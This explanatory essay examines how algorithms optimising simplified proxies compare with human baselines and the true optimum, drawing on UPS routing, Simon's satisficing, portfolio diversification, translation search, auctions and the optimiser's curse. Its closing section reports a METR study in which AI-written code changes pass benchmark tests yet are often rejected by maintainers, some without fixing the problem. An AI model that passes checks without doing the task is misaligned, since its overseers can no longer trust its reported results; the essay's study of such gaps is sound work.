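# When an algorithm beats people at a simplified objective: does the distance from the true optimum matter?

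## What is a simplified objective, and why optimise one?

In optimisation, an objective is the quantity that a procedure makes as large or as small as it can. A program that plans delivery rounds might have total distance as its objective. It searches through possible orders of visiting the day's addresses and returns the shortest round it finds. The people who send, carry and receive the parcels also want deliveries at convenient hours, drivers who get home unhurt, and somewhere to park. The *true objective* is everything that the people concerned want from the outcome, whether or not anyone can write it down. Distance is a *proxy*, a simplified, measurable objective that the algorithm optimises in place of the true one. The *human baseline* is the outcome that people reach without the algorithm, judged by the true objective. In this example, it is the rounds that experienced drivers plan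 themselves.

Algorithms now beat people at many proxies, from route length to the number of tests a piece of software passes. Measured by the true objective, their results may be better or worse than the human baseline, and either way may be far from the best possible outcome. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each had to consider how much that distance matters.

### A delivery round in practice

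The delivery company UPS encountered the difference between a proxy and the true objective while building ORION, the program that by 2016 was giving 55,000 American drivers the order of their stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), all UPS staff, describe the project in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. Their first version looked for a cheap route that kept the promised delivery times, and it showed savings in laboratory tests. A team then followed the routes in a car over several months and concluded that the drivers could not use them.

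The reasons are typical of what a cost figure leaves out. Loaders had packed each van roughly in the order of the usual route, so a driver on a new route would lose time looking for parcels. The program scheduled deliveries to some businesses near the end of the day, when those customers expected the driver to collect parcels. Drivers with a regular pattern could avoid a school when the children came out, but the computed routes had no steady pattern from day to day. The maps also contained errors, which changing the objective would not have fixed.

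For the second version the engineers put some of these things into the objective. They worked out from past deliveries how early or late in the round each customer usually came, and penalised routes that strayed outside those bounds. They also penalised legs with left turns or zigzags on a busy street, because both probably make accidents more likely. Drivers could use these routes, and on average the program's adjustments to the customary round were better than the drivers' own. UPS expected ORION to cut 100 million miles of driving and save $300–400 million a year, for a total outlay of $295 million. The estimate comes from inside the company, though from a unit that answers to the finance chief and had no stake in the project. Holland and colleagues concede that the program is "not as good as it can be", and some drivers still do better. Part of that shortfall is search error, since a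 fast approximate method can miss the route that scores best on the objective, and part is objective error, since the objective still ranks some routes wrongly.

Amazon's drivers, too, often depart from the routes the company's software computes. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, quote the company's explanation that drivers know which roads are awkward, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together, and that existing planning models capture none of this. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, add petrol stations and narrow streets to the list and observe that such knowledge is hard to model.

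### Why anyone simplifies

Some of what people want is hard to measure, so they measure a proxy instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives the examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and GDP when we care about welfare. A proxy can be simple in more than one way. Route length leaves out whole features of the outcome, such as parking. Another proxy might keep every feature but combine them with a cruder formula, for example by adding two of them with equal weight because nobody knows the right weights. A proxy can also measure something nobody values for itself, because people believe it rises and falls with what they do value.

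Other problems would be too hard to solve exactly even if a planner could measure everything. A UPS driver makes about 150 stops, which can be ordered in more than 10²⁶² ways. With delivery windows added, the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that nobody has a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. UPS tested an exact formulation and found it too slow, since drivers leave as soon as their vans are full. One wasted minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year.

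In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) describes two options for a planner who cannot compute the best decision in the real world. One is to simplify the problem until its optimum can be computed, and then compute it. The other is to keep a more realistic description and accept an answer that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. In its simplest form, a person sets an aspiration level and takes the first alternative that reaches it. For example, someone looking for a flat might set a maximum rent and commuting time and take the first flat that meets both. With experience, they raise the aspiration level if good alternatives are plentiful and lower it if they are scarce, and they never need to know which flat would have been best.

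Simon argued that a planner who optimises a simplified model is also satisficing, because the solution is optimal only in the model and its quality in practice depends on how closely the model matches reality. The alternative is to look for a satisfactory solution in a more realistic model, and Simon wrote that "Neither approach, in general, dominates the other". Optimising the simplified model guarantees the best solution only to the simplified problem, while a search of the realistic model addresses something closer to the real problem without that guarantee. Which does better depends on how much the omitted detail matters and how poor the search of the realistic model is, and a planner can seldom know either in advance. Simon (1996) later wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that, in his experience, the optimal decision in the simplified model will rarely be optimal in reality but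 will often be satisfactory. He thought the gap between a satisfactory decision and the best one mattered a great deal, whereas Milton Friedman held that it was of no great importance and that economists could therefore go on assuming that firms optimise.

### Optimal in the model

Simon's example of the first way comes from work he did in the 1950s with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. A factory faces orders that rise and fall unpredictably. It can change its output and workforce with every swing, or keep production steady and let a stock of finished goods absorb the difference. Both cost money. Finding the cheapest rule in the general case would require dynamic programming, which works out the best decision for every situation the factory might be in, counting each decision's effect on later months. A thousand possible stock levels and a hundred workforce sizes already make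 100,000 situations a month, each with its own range of decisions and possible sales. Planners at the time had only desk calculators and, a little later, early computers.

The way out was to assume that all the costs are quadratic, so that the cost of missing some desired level grows with the square of the miss. The best decision then becomes a linear function, a weighted sum that a clerk can work out. A toy version with a single month shows why. Let *L* be last month's production, *I* the stock in hand, *T* the stock that the factory would like to have at the end of the month, and *D* the month's sales, which nobody knows yet. The factory chooses production *P* to minimise the expected value of

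(P − L)² + (I + P − D − T)²

The left-hand term is the cost of changing production and the right-hand term the cost of ending with the wrong stock. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so uncertainty about sales adds a fixed amount, the variance of *D*, which no choice of *P* can alter. Setting the derivative to zero gives

P = (L + T − I + E[D]) / 2

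where E[D] is expected sales. If last month's production was 100, the stock in hand and the desired stock are both 50, and expected sales are 140, the factory should make 120.

The factory should make 120 units if sales of 140 are certain, and also if sales are equally likely to be 80 or 200. Simon singles out the fact that the rule uses only expected values and ignores the rest of the probability distribution. This is also where the model differs from the real problem. If sales are certain to be 140, the factory ends the month with 30 units in stock. If they could be 80 or 200, it has a 50% chance of leaving 30 orders unfilled. A manager who knows that disappointed customers do not come back would make more than 120, but the simple formula depends on a squared cost, which treats a surplus and a shortage of the same size as equally bad. Simon concludes that the rule gives optimal decisions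 for the simplified world and, at best, satisfactory ones for the real problem.

Holt, Modigliani and Simon (1955), in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*, also called their rule's decisions the best possible only in a sense that they defined. They proposed judging the rule's worth separately, by whether it outperformed the methods people already used, after allowing for the cost of using it. Holt, Modigliani and Muth (1956) applied this test to a paint company and found that, by independent estimates of cost, the rule would have done significantly better than the managers.

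More than twenty years later, *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* (1978) found no report of any company using the rule. It also reworked the paint company's figures and showed that the managers could have achieved nearly all of the saving with a single correction to the size of their buffer stock. The rule did beat the managers, but much of its advantage seems to have come from that one mistake.

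### People use substitutes too

Simon's field work suggests that the people an algorithm is compared with also pursue simplified objectives. In Milwaukee in 1934–35 he studied public playgrounds that the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the programme's aims, and neither seemed to be trying to expand their own agency, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook economic solution was to shift money until the last dollar did equal good in either use, but nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance, and each judged spending by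 that picture.

Simon calls this *subgoal identification*. When people cannot connect an organisation's goals to particular actions, they judge decisions by lesser goals that they can connect to actions. Their training, surroundings and self-interest all influence which goals they use. Simon and a colleague later found the same pattern in data that happened to be available on what executives saw as the main problems of a company described in a business casebook. Executives from sales and accounting mostly saw a sales problem, and those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

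UPS also had subgoals, and its engineers found that some of the company's long-standing performance measures conflicted with the purpose of the new system. During a demonstration ride in 2007, the vice president for industrial engineering asked whether the company had spent years "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it". Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, applies as much to companies that track performance on paper as to those that use computers.

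For the same reason, a difference between what drivers do and what a program recommends does not by itself show which is right. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) analyses real Amazon routes and finds that drivers have a strong tendency to finish one cluster of neighbouring zones before starting the next, whereas a model based on distance alone weaves between clusters. Building two levels of this clustering into the model cut its mismatch with the real routes from 0.0632 to 0.0573 on Amazon's scale, and adjusting the travel costs to fit the data cut it to 0.0533. The drivers therefore depart from the distance-based route systematically. They may do so out of good judgement about parking and walking, out of habit, or because of the software itself, since Cook, Held and Helsgaun think the large-scale shape of these routes probably comes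 from the tours that Amazon's algorithms give drivers.

### Two ways to count the loss

A proxy can thus fall short of the best possible outcome or of what people were already doing, and Neth defines a loss for each. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true value of the best possible outcome minus the true value of the proxy's outcome. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the starting situation minus the true value of the proxy's outcome, so it is negative when the proxy has improved things. Where people already do the job and would otherwise carry on as before, the starting situation is the human baseline.

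Suppose people could score a delivery round out of 100, counting everything they want from it. Drivers who plan their own rounds score 60, and the best possible round would score 80. One program minimises only distance, and its rounds score 50, much as UPS's first attempt disappointed the people who tried it. Another program allows for van loading, customers' habits and dangerous turns, and its rounds score 72.

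| What the program optimises | True value of its rounds | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 50 | 80 − 50 = 30 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Distance with practical limits | 72 | 80 − 72 = 8 | 60 − 72 = −12 |

For each program, the two losses differ by 20, the amount by which the drivers could still have improved. The ideal loss can therefore never be smaller than the actual loss, and when the ideal loss is positive, the actual loss can be positive or negative. Neth highlights the case in the lower row, where the ideal loss is positive and the actual loss is negative, although the paper's main argument is that proxies pursued far enough tend to leave things worse than they were.

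By Neth's comparison, the ideal loss is also the most effort worth putting into discovering and pursuing the true objective, if that effort is measured on the same scale. A company with the more careful program should put at most 8 points' worth of effort into finding out everything else that people want from a delivery round, while a company with the distance-only program could justify up to 30.

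The more careful program is 12 points better than the drivers and 8 points worse than perfect. The gain is easier for people to check than the loss, because they can estimate it by comparing the old rounds with the new ones, both of which they have seen, whereas nobody has ever driven the perfect round.

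## Does it matter that the answer is not the best possible?

The UPS program falls short of the perfect delivery round partly because of search error and partly because of objective error. *Search error* is the shortfall between the program's answer and the best answer by the proxy. *Objective error* is the difference between an outcome's value by the proxy and its value by the true objective. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) draws the same distinction for translation software, where a search error means that the program misses the highest-scoring translation and a model error means that a worse translation scores higher than a better one. More computing power reduces search error but not objective error, and it can even make the results worse.

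### How much the two errors can cost

A short calculation gives the most that the two errors can cost together. Write *v* for the true value of an option and *p* for the value that the proxy gives it. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε on any option, and that the program stops at an answer *a* whose score is within δ of the best score available. Let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then

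v(a) ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ p(b) − δ − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε − δ

The ideal proxy loss, v(b) − v(a), is at most 2ε + δ. This bound includes the limit on objective error, ε, twice, once for the program's answer, a, and once for the best option, b, and adds the limit on search error, δ.

Suppose a company wants only the quickest round. Its program estimates how long each round will take, with an error of at most 10 minutes, and picks a round whose estimate is within 1 minute of the shortest. That round can take at most 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 minutes longer than the quickest one. This worst case could happen if the quickest round takes 400 minutes but is estimated at 410, and the program picks a round estimated at 411 that takes 421.

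The same reasoning works for the comparison with people. If *h* is the human answer, then

v(a) − v(h) ≥ p(a) − p(h) − 2ε

An answer that beats the human one by more than 2ε on the proxy is therefore also better on the true objective. If the program's round is estimated to be 30 minutes shorter than the driver's, it will be at least 10 minutes shorter on the road. An estimated gain of 15 minutes would not guarantee a shorter round, since the real result could be anything from 35 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost.

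This condition does not include search error, so a company can know that its program beats its drivers without knowing how close the program comes to the best possible score. In the comparison with the ideal, a perfect solver would lower the worst-case loss only from 21 minutes to 20, while halving the error in the time estimates would lower it to 11. When ε is much larger than δ, a better solver improves the company's guarantee only slightly.

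The 2ε term is a worst case, because only differences between errors matter. If the program leaves out 10 minutes of loading on every round, all its estimates are 10 minutes too low, but it still picks the right round. The full 2ε arises only when the proxy makes the program's answer look better than it is by ε and the alternative look worse than it is by ε.

### Why the limit on objective error is hard to trust

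The weak premise in both results is that ε holds for *every* option. A company can check its estimates against rounds that its drivers have driven, but a solver also searches among rounds that nobody has driven or ever would. A feature that varies little among ordinary rounds, and so seems safe to leave out, may vary widely among the rounds nobody would drive.

*I got paid minimum wage to solve an impossible problem* describes how Petersen, a computer science student who had to sweep the whole floor of an Albert Heijn supermarket for work, wrote a program to find the shortest route. The program treated each floor tile as a point to visit and used simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to a route, accepting even changes that lengthen it at first and only improvements by the end. After about a billion changes, the route covered the floor and was almost as short as possible, but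 it had so many sharp turns that no one could sensibly have swept it.

A program that minimises only distance won't necessarily avoid sharp turns. In an empty rectangular room, sweeping back and forth in straight lines covers the floor by the shortest possible route, because the sweeper moves only between neighbouring tiles, but a jagged route can be equally short. Suppose that each sharp turn takes the sweeper one second. Routes that people would naturally walk might have between 50 and 100 turns, so ignoring turns would misjudge the difference in time between any two of them by less than a minute. A computed route with 1,000 turns would take at least 15 minutes longer than a natural route of the same length. Someone who had measured the error ε on ordinary routes would therefore have put it far too low.

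Petersen fixed the problem by adding a penalty for turns, which gave a smoother and slightly longer route. A larger penalty makes the route smoother and longer still, and the right setting depends on how hard it is for the sweeper to turn. Petersen never used either route at work, so nobody has timed them.

### Optimised portfolios against equal shares

Investment offers a much larger test of what happens when people solve a rough model exactly. In the standard model, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor divides money among assets to get the highest expected return after a deduction for risk. A formula gives the exact optimum from each asset's expected return and a table of how the returns vary together, so there is no search error. But nobody knows the expected returns, so investors estimate them from past data, and the errors in those estimates become objective error.

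*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 such optimising models with 1/N, the rule of putting an equal share into each of the *N* available assets. Earlier research had found that many investors divide their money in roughly this way, so 1/N is also a rough human baseline.

An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), describes the tests, which used seven sets of monthly returns. Each month, the researchers used the previous 120 months of returns to set each model's portfolio weights, then calculated what those weights returned in the following month. Using 60 months instead gave similar results. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. They also measured how much trading each model required and the certain return that an investor would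 accept in place of the risky one.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares on any of the three measures. For ten sectors of the American stock market plus the market as a whole, equal shares had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.1876. The best possible weights in hindsight had about twice that, 0.3848, but the weights an optimiser chose from past data had 0.0794.

The draft gives a two-asset example of how this can happen. Both assets have a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best choice is to put half the money in each. If the investor estimates a return of 9% for one of them, the model puts 635% of the money into that asset and sells short 535% of the other to pay for it. By the investor's figures, this portfolio has an expected return of about 14.4%. Its true expected return is 8%, the same as for the equal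 split, but its standard deviation is about 26% instead of 20%. An error of one percentage point in one input therefore makes the investor overvalue the chosen portfolio by more than six points, compared with half a point for the equal split. Because the model doesn't limit the weights, ε has no limit either. With the real data, the weight on a single stock index sometimes exceeded 100,000%.

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data an optimiser needs. If the investor already knows how the returns vary together and has to estimate only their averages, the optimised portfolio is expected to do better than equal shares when

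S*² − Sₑ² > N / M

where *S\** is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio, *Sₑ* that of equal shares, *N* the number of assets and *M* the number of months of data. The left side is what perfect information would add and the right side is the cost of estimating. With 25 assets and 120 months, the right side is 0.21. For comparison, Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, take 0.14 a month as close to the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500, and the square of that is only 0.02. When the investor has to estimate everything, the published study puts the requirement at around 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50.

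The figure of six thousand months, or five hundred years, became part of a popular story about the power of simple rules. Collins retells the story in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* but warns that the research behind it is messier. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares only as a benchmark and did not recommend them. They expected optimising to win when there is a long run of data, few assets, and a large true advantage to gain.

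The best-known reply is *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010). They argue that the problem is using short runs of recent returns as forecasts, which often gives implausible expectations. When they used longer runs, or simple made-up but plausible assumptions, the optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeated the argument under the same title on the website of State Street, an investment firm that employs some of them. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019) also found, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, that investors with even a modest ability to forecast gain substantially from optimising.

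This disagrees less with the original study than the titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should put more effort into estimating expected returns. Both sides blame the inputs, and neither thinks a better solver would help.

Whether a particular model now beats equal shares depends heavily on the data. In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study with returns up to 2023; the original data stopped in 2004. Again, no model beat equal shares on every dataset and measure, although more models did so on at least some. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for the plain Markowitz model in both studies; the later study's ratios are after trading costs.

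| Assets | Data up to | Best weights in hindsight | Weights from past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 2004 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| US sectors | 2023 | 0.486 | 0.140 | 0.219 |
| International indexes | 2004 | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| International indexes | 2023 | 0.273 | 0.044 | 0.092 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 2004 | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 2023 | 0.695 | 0.422 | 0.194 |

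In the bottom row the optimiser does more than twice as well as equal shares (1/N), although it earned nothing on the same kind of assets in the earlier period. A working paper by Li suggests caution about such wins, because a test on only a few datasets can suffer from selection bias. Li therefore compares 1/N over many datasets with 13 rules that other researchers had reported as better.

This is partly because a small deviation from an optimum usually makes the result only slightly worse. In the factory example that followed Simon's work on production planning, the best output was 120 units, which has a cost of 800 in the model's units if sales are certain to be 140. Making 122 raises the cost to 808, and making 130 raises it to 1,000, so a deviation five times as large raises the cost by 25 times as much. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) applies this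 to portfolios. A simple rule that is nearly right loses only a tiny amount, while an optimiser working from estimates makes large changes to its weights for potential gains that are just as tiny.

Equal shares are also often nearly optimal. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) proves that they give the lowest possible risk exactly when every asset has the same total covariance with the whole group, and finds that many real datasets come close to meeting this condition. Over longer horizons, where the patterns in the data are steadier, optimised weights become more competitive. Yuan and Zhou show that 1/N approaches the true optimum as the number of assets grows, provided a single common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out. So the rule succeeds partly because it happens to suit the problem. In a problem where equal treatment is far from optimal,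 a rough model could easily do better.

### When an exact optimum is worth having

An exact solution can still help diagnose why an answer is bad. When an approximate search returns a bad answer, the cause may be the search or the objective. If the answer is provably the best by the objective and is still bad, the objective is wrong.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search for the most probable translation from English to German. Translation software of the time gave every possible translation a probability and looked for the most probable one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more possible translations of 20 pieces or fewer than atoms in the observable universe, so programs used *beam search*, which builds a translation from left to right and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings at each step. Adding a word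 always lowers a translation's probability, so Stahlberg and Byrne's program could search exactly by abandoning only those beginnings that were already less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

They ran both methods on 2,169 sentences and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation and has a maximum of 100. Beam search scored 30.3, although it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Exact search always found it but scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

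The probabilities were biased towards short outputs, but search errors had hidden this, so a researcher could have supposed until then that a better search would give better translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search produce translations of the same length as beam search did, both scored 37.0 on the smaller set of sentences in that test. With length controlled, the remaining search error did not measurably affect the score. This is consistent with the worst-case bound, which limits only how bad the result can be. A better search lowers that limit by at most δ, but the actual result can get much better or, as with the empty translations, much worse.

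Scale is a more ordinary reason to care about search error. At UPS, one minute per driver per day adds up to more than 900 hours of work a day. Saving that minute is worthwhile even if the company's time estimates are off by 10 minutes, because a round that is estimated to be a minute shorter will, on average, take about a minute less to drive. This holds only if the estimates are no worse for the rounds found by extra searching, and they often are worse, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Simon reported some agreement among economists that formal rules for when and how much to reorder had significantly reduced the average inventories of American firms. That is evidence that calculating helps, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction depended on finding the exact optimum.

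Some auctions need the exact optimum for another reason. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) method extends this to auctions of many items at once, such as broadcasting licences, where a bidder may want particular combinations. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the greatest total value according to the bids, and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part. A bidder's profit equals the total value of the allocation minus an amount that the bidder cannot change, so a bidder who bids honestly gets the auctioneer to maximise that profit.

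The argument depends on the auctioneer finding the maximum, and with many items that problem is NP-complete. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show what can go wrong when the auctioneer doesn't find it. Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. Suppose a poor algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Bob gets it for $1 million. Alice would do better to bid $1.5 million, since she would then come second and get the item for $1 million. Bob would then want to bid below her, and so on. No bidder has a safe strategy, and even Carol, who values the item least, may win.

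That algorithm is deliberately bad, but Nisan and Ronen prove that the problem is nearly universal. They call an algorithm reasonable if it always gives an item that only one bidder wants to that bidder. When an auction for combinations of items uses VCG payments with any reasonable algorithm that falls short of the optimum, bidders can sometimes gain by lying. The auctioneer learns what people want from their bids, so a search error can also make the objective wrong by giving bidders a reason to lie.

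An auctioneer can keep bidders honest by considering only a limited set of allocations and finding the exact best among them, which is Simon's option of simplifying a problem until its optimum can be computed. But the best allocation in that set can be worth much less than the best overall. Dobzinski and Nisan (2006), in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms*, studied auctions of many identical units. If the bids are honest, fast algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the greatest total value, but a fast method that relies on VCG payments to keep bidders honest can guarantee only half of it. Nisan and Ronen propose a compromise in which bidders may submit, along with their true values, alternative inputs for the algorithm to try. A bidder who thinks a lie would lead to a better allocation can then ask the auctioneer to test it instead of telling it.

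### Using a human answer to find the fault

For most problems no one can compute the exact optimum, so Stahlberg and Byrne's method is not available. A good human answer can sometimes be used in place of the optimum. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng (2022) describes what he calls the optimization verification test. His example is a program that learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, a manoeuvre that human pilots practise. An engineer writes a reward function that scores each flight on qualities such as a smooth descent and an accurate landing, and the program tries to find the flight with the highest reward. Its landings are bumpier and less safe than a human pilot's.

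The engineer should then calculate the reward for the pilot's flight. If it is higher than the reward for the program's flight, the reward function ranks the two correctly, but the program failed to find a flight as good as the pilot's, so the engineer should work on the search. If the pilot's reward is the same or lower, the reward function is wrong, because it does not favour the better flight. UPS's first routing program, which produced cheap but unusable routes, had this second problem.

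Ng recommends repeating the test over many mistakes and counting how many come from the objective and how many from the search. If the objective causes 95% of them and the search causes 5%, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the mistakes.

The test also gives a minimum for ε. Suppose a program's round is estimated to be 15 minutes shorter than a driver's but takes 10 minutes longer on the road. The estimated difference is then wrong by 25 minutes, so at least one of the two estimates is off by 12.5 minutes or more, and an assumed limit of 10 minutes is too low. However many comparisons succeed, they can't prove that a limit holds for routes nobody has tried.

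Evidence that the search is at fault does not show that the objective is correct. The reward function may correctly rank the pilot's flight above the program's and still score other flights incorrectly. The engineer will discover those errors only when the search improves enough to reach those flights.

The test needs an answer better than the program's, but not a perfect one. Some UPS drivers still plan better rounds than the company's software, so their rounds can be used. Once a program does better than every person, its answers will normally also score higher than theirs on the proxy, and the comparison no longer shows how much better the program could have done or which error is holding it back. Another program can sometimes supply the better answer. In lecture slides, Ng applies the same test to two learning algorithms, using the more accurate one to find out why the other falls short.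 But someone still has to be able to tell which answer is better without relying on the proxy.

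## Is the machine better at the task or only at the score?

When a company reports that its program is better than people, it has usually compared the two on a score, often the one its engineers built the program to raise. The program's lead may come from better work or from errors in the score. To find out which, someone has to judge the answers by a different measure. When researchers have done this, the lead has sometimes remained and sometimes shrunk or disappeared.

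### The optimiser's curse

Even if a score is right on average for every option, it will tend to be too favorable for the option that someone picks because of it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose that two delivery rounds would each take 400 minutes, and that a program's estimate for each is equally likely to be 390 or 410, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the round with the lower one, which has a 75% chance of being 390. The chosen round's estimate therefore averages 395 minutes, so the round will take five minutes longer than estimated on average.

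The general argument takes one line. With *v* for true value and *p* for the proxy's value as before, let *a* be the option with the highest score and *b* the truly best one. Then

p(a) − v(a) ≥ p(a) − v(b) ≥ p(b) − v(b)

The left-hand step holds because no option is truly better than *b*, and the right-hand step holds because no option scores higher than *a*. If the scores are right on average, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference must average zero or more. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) gives this proof along with Smith and Winkler's examples.

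The excess grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler took options that all have a true value of zero and gave each estimate an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, and about 2 with 30.

Selecting the best score matters for comparisons with people because the human result is usually a single one that nobody selected for its score. A laboratory might test ten versions of a program, all exactly as good as a human expert, score each once with the same kind of error, and publish the best. On average, the published version would appear to beat the expert by 1.54 standard deviations of that error.

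Ten equally good options are the worst case. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the excess falls to 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. If the values are −2, 0 and 2, the excess is 0.21 and the chooser is right 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation; the original article had put the two excesses at 0.22 and 0.05. Errors that all options share also reduce the effect. If the two delivery rounds always had the same error, the chosen estimate would average 400 minutes and the planner would not be disappointed on average.

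The curse is a fault in the forecast and need not be a fault in the choice, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out. When the estimates are all equally reliable and there is no other reason to favour one option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The chooser should simply expect less from it. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis:

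corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior expectation

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal works through an example with charities. Their true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The correction therefore multiplies every estimate by α = 0.8, which turns an estimate of 250 lives into 200 and leaves the charities in the same order. In 10,000 simulated choices among 30 such charities, the uncorrected estimate for the winner was typically about 50 lives too high, while the corrected estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

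The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. For charities whose estimates have errors of 200 lives, α is only 0.2, so an estimate of 500 lives shrinks to 100 and falls behind the well-studied charity at 200. When titotal mixed 15 charities of each kind, the highest raw estimate belonged to a poorly studied charity 93% of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. A program that searches widely can have the same problem, because the score is often least reliable for the unusual answers it finds.

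Outside a simulation, nobody knows the spread of the true values or of the errors, so the right amount of shrinkage has to be guessed. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence for their main effect comes almost entirely from one experiment. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta propose a shrinkage method for online experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025). In these experiments, a company often uses the same data to pick the winning version of a product and to report how much better it is.

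If the errors are random noise, a simpler fix is to measure the winner again. The second measurement played no part in the choice, so it is right on average. But if the score is consistently wrong about the winner, a second measurement of the same kind will repeat the mistake.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large that mistake can be. The paper examines programs that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Nobody can observe how a family would have fared in another city, so researchers have usually estimated a program's benefit with a statistical model like the one the program uses to choose cities. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees and cities so that no method of assignment could do better than chance. The usual evaluation still showed a gain in employment of about 60%, within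 the 22–75% range that published studies had reported for real refugees. Evaluating the program with a separate model trained on separate data does not reliably prevent this error, because both models can have the same biases.

Of 55 articles in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such programs, 53 relied on a model's predictions. If the original assignments were random, a safer method is to count only the people who happened to be sent where the program would have sent them, and weight their results to represent everyone. One of the teams behind the refugee programs has since used a method that does not depend on a model's predictions, and reports that the gains are real. The simulation therefore discredits this way of measuring gains but does not show whether the programs work.

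### Code that passes the tests

Software offers a more direct check, because the people who maintain a program can read a proposed change and say whether they would accept it. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An AI system writes a change to the code, and the problem counts as solved if the change passes automatic tests. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported the results of showing such changes to the projects' own maintainers.

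Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's problems. As a control, METR mixed in 47 changes that human programmers had written for the same problems and that the projects had adopted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They said whether they would accept it and, if not, gave the main reason.

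The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, even though all of them had passed the tests and gone into use. So a maintainer's verdict is also an imperfect measure of whether a change is good. Part of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the maintainers judged the human changes to be, on average, about 90% of the way to acceptable. METR adjusted for the disagreement by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

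After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. The result was nearly the same when METR counted a change as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% complete.

Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the problem even though they passed the tests. The reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of accepted changes rose little, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. A count of accepted changes would mostly miss this progress.

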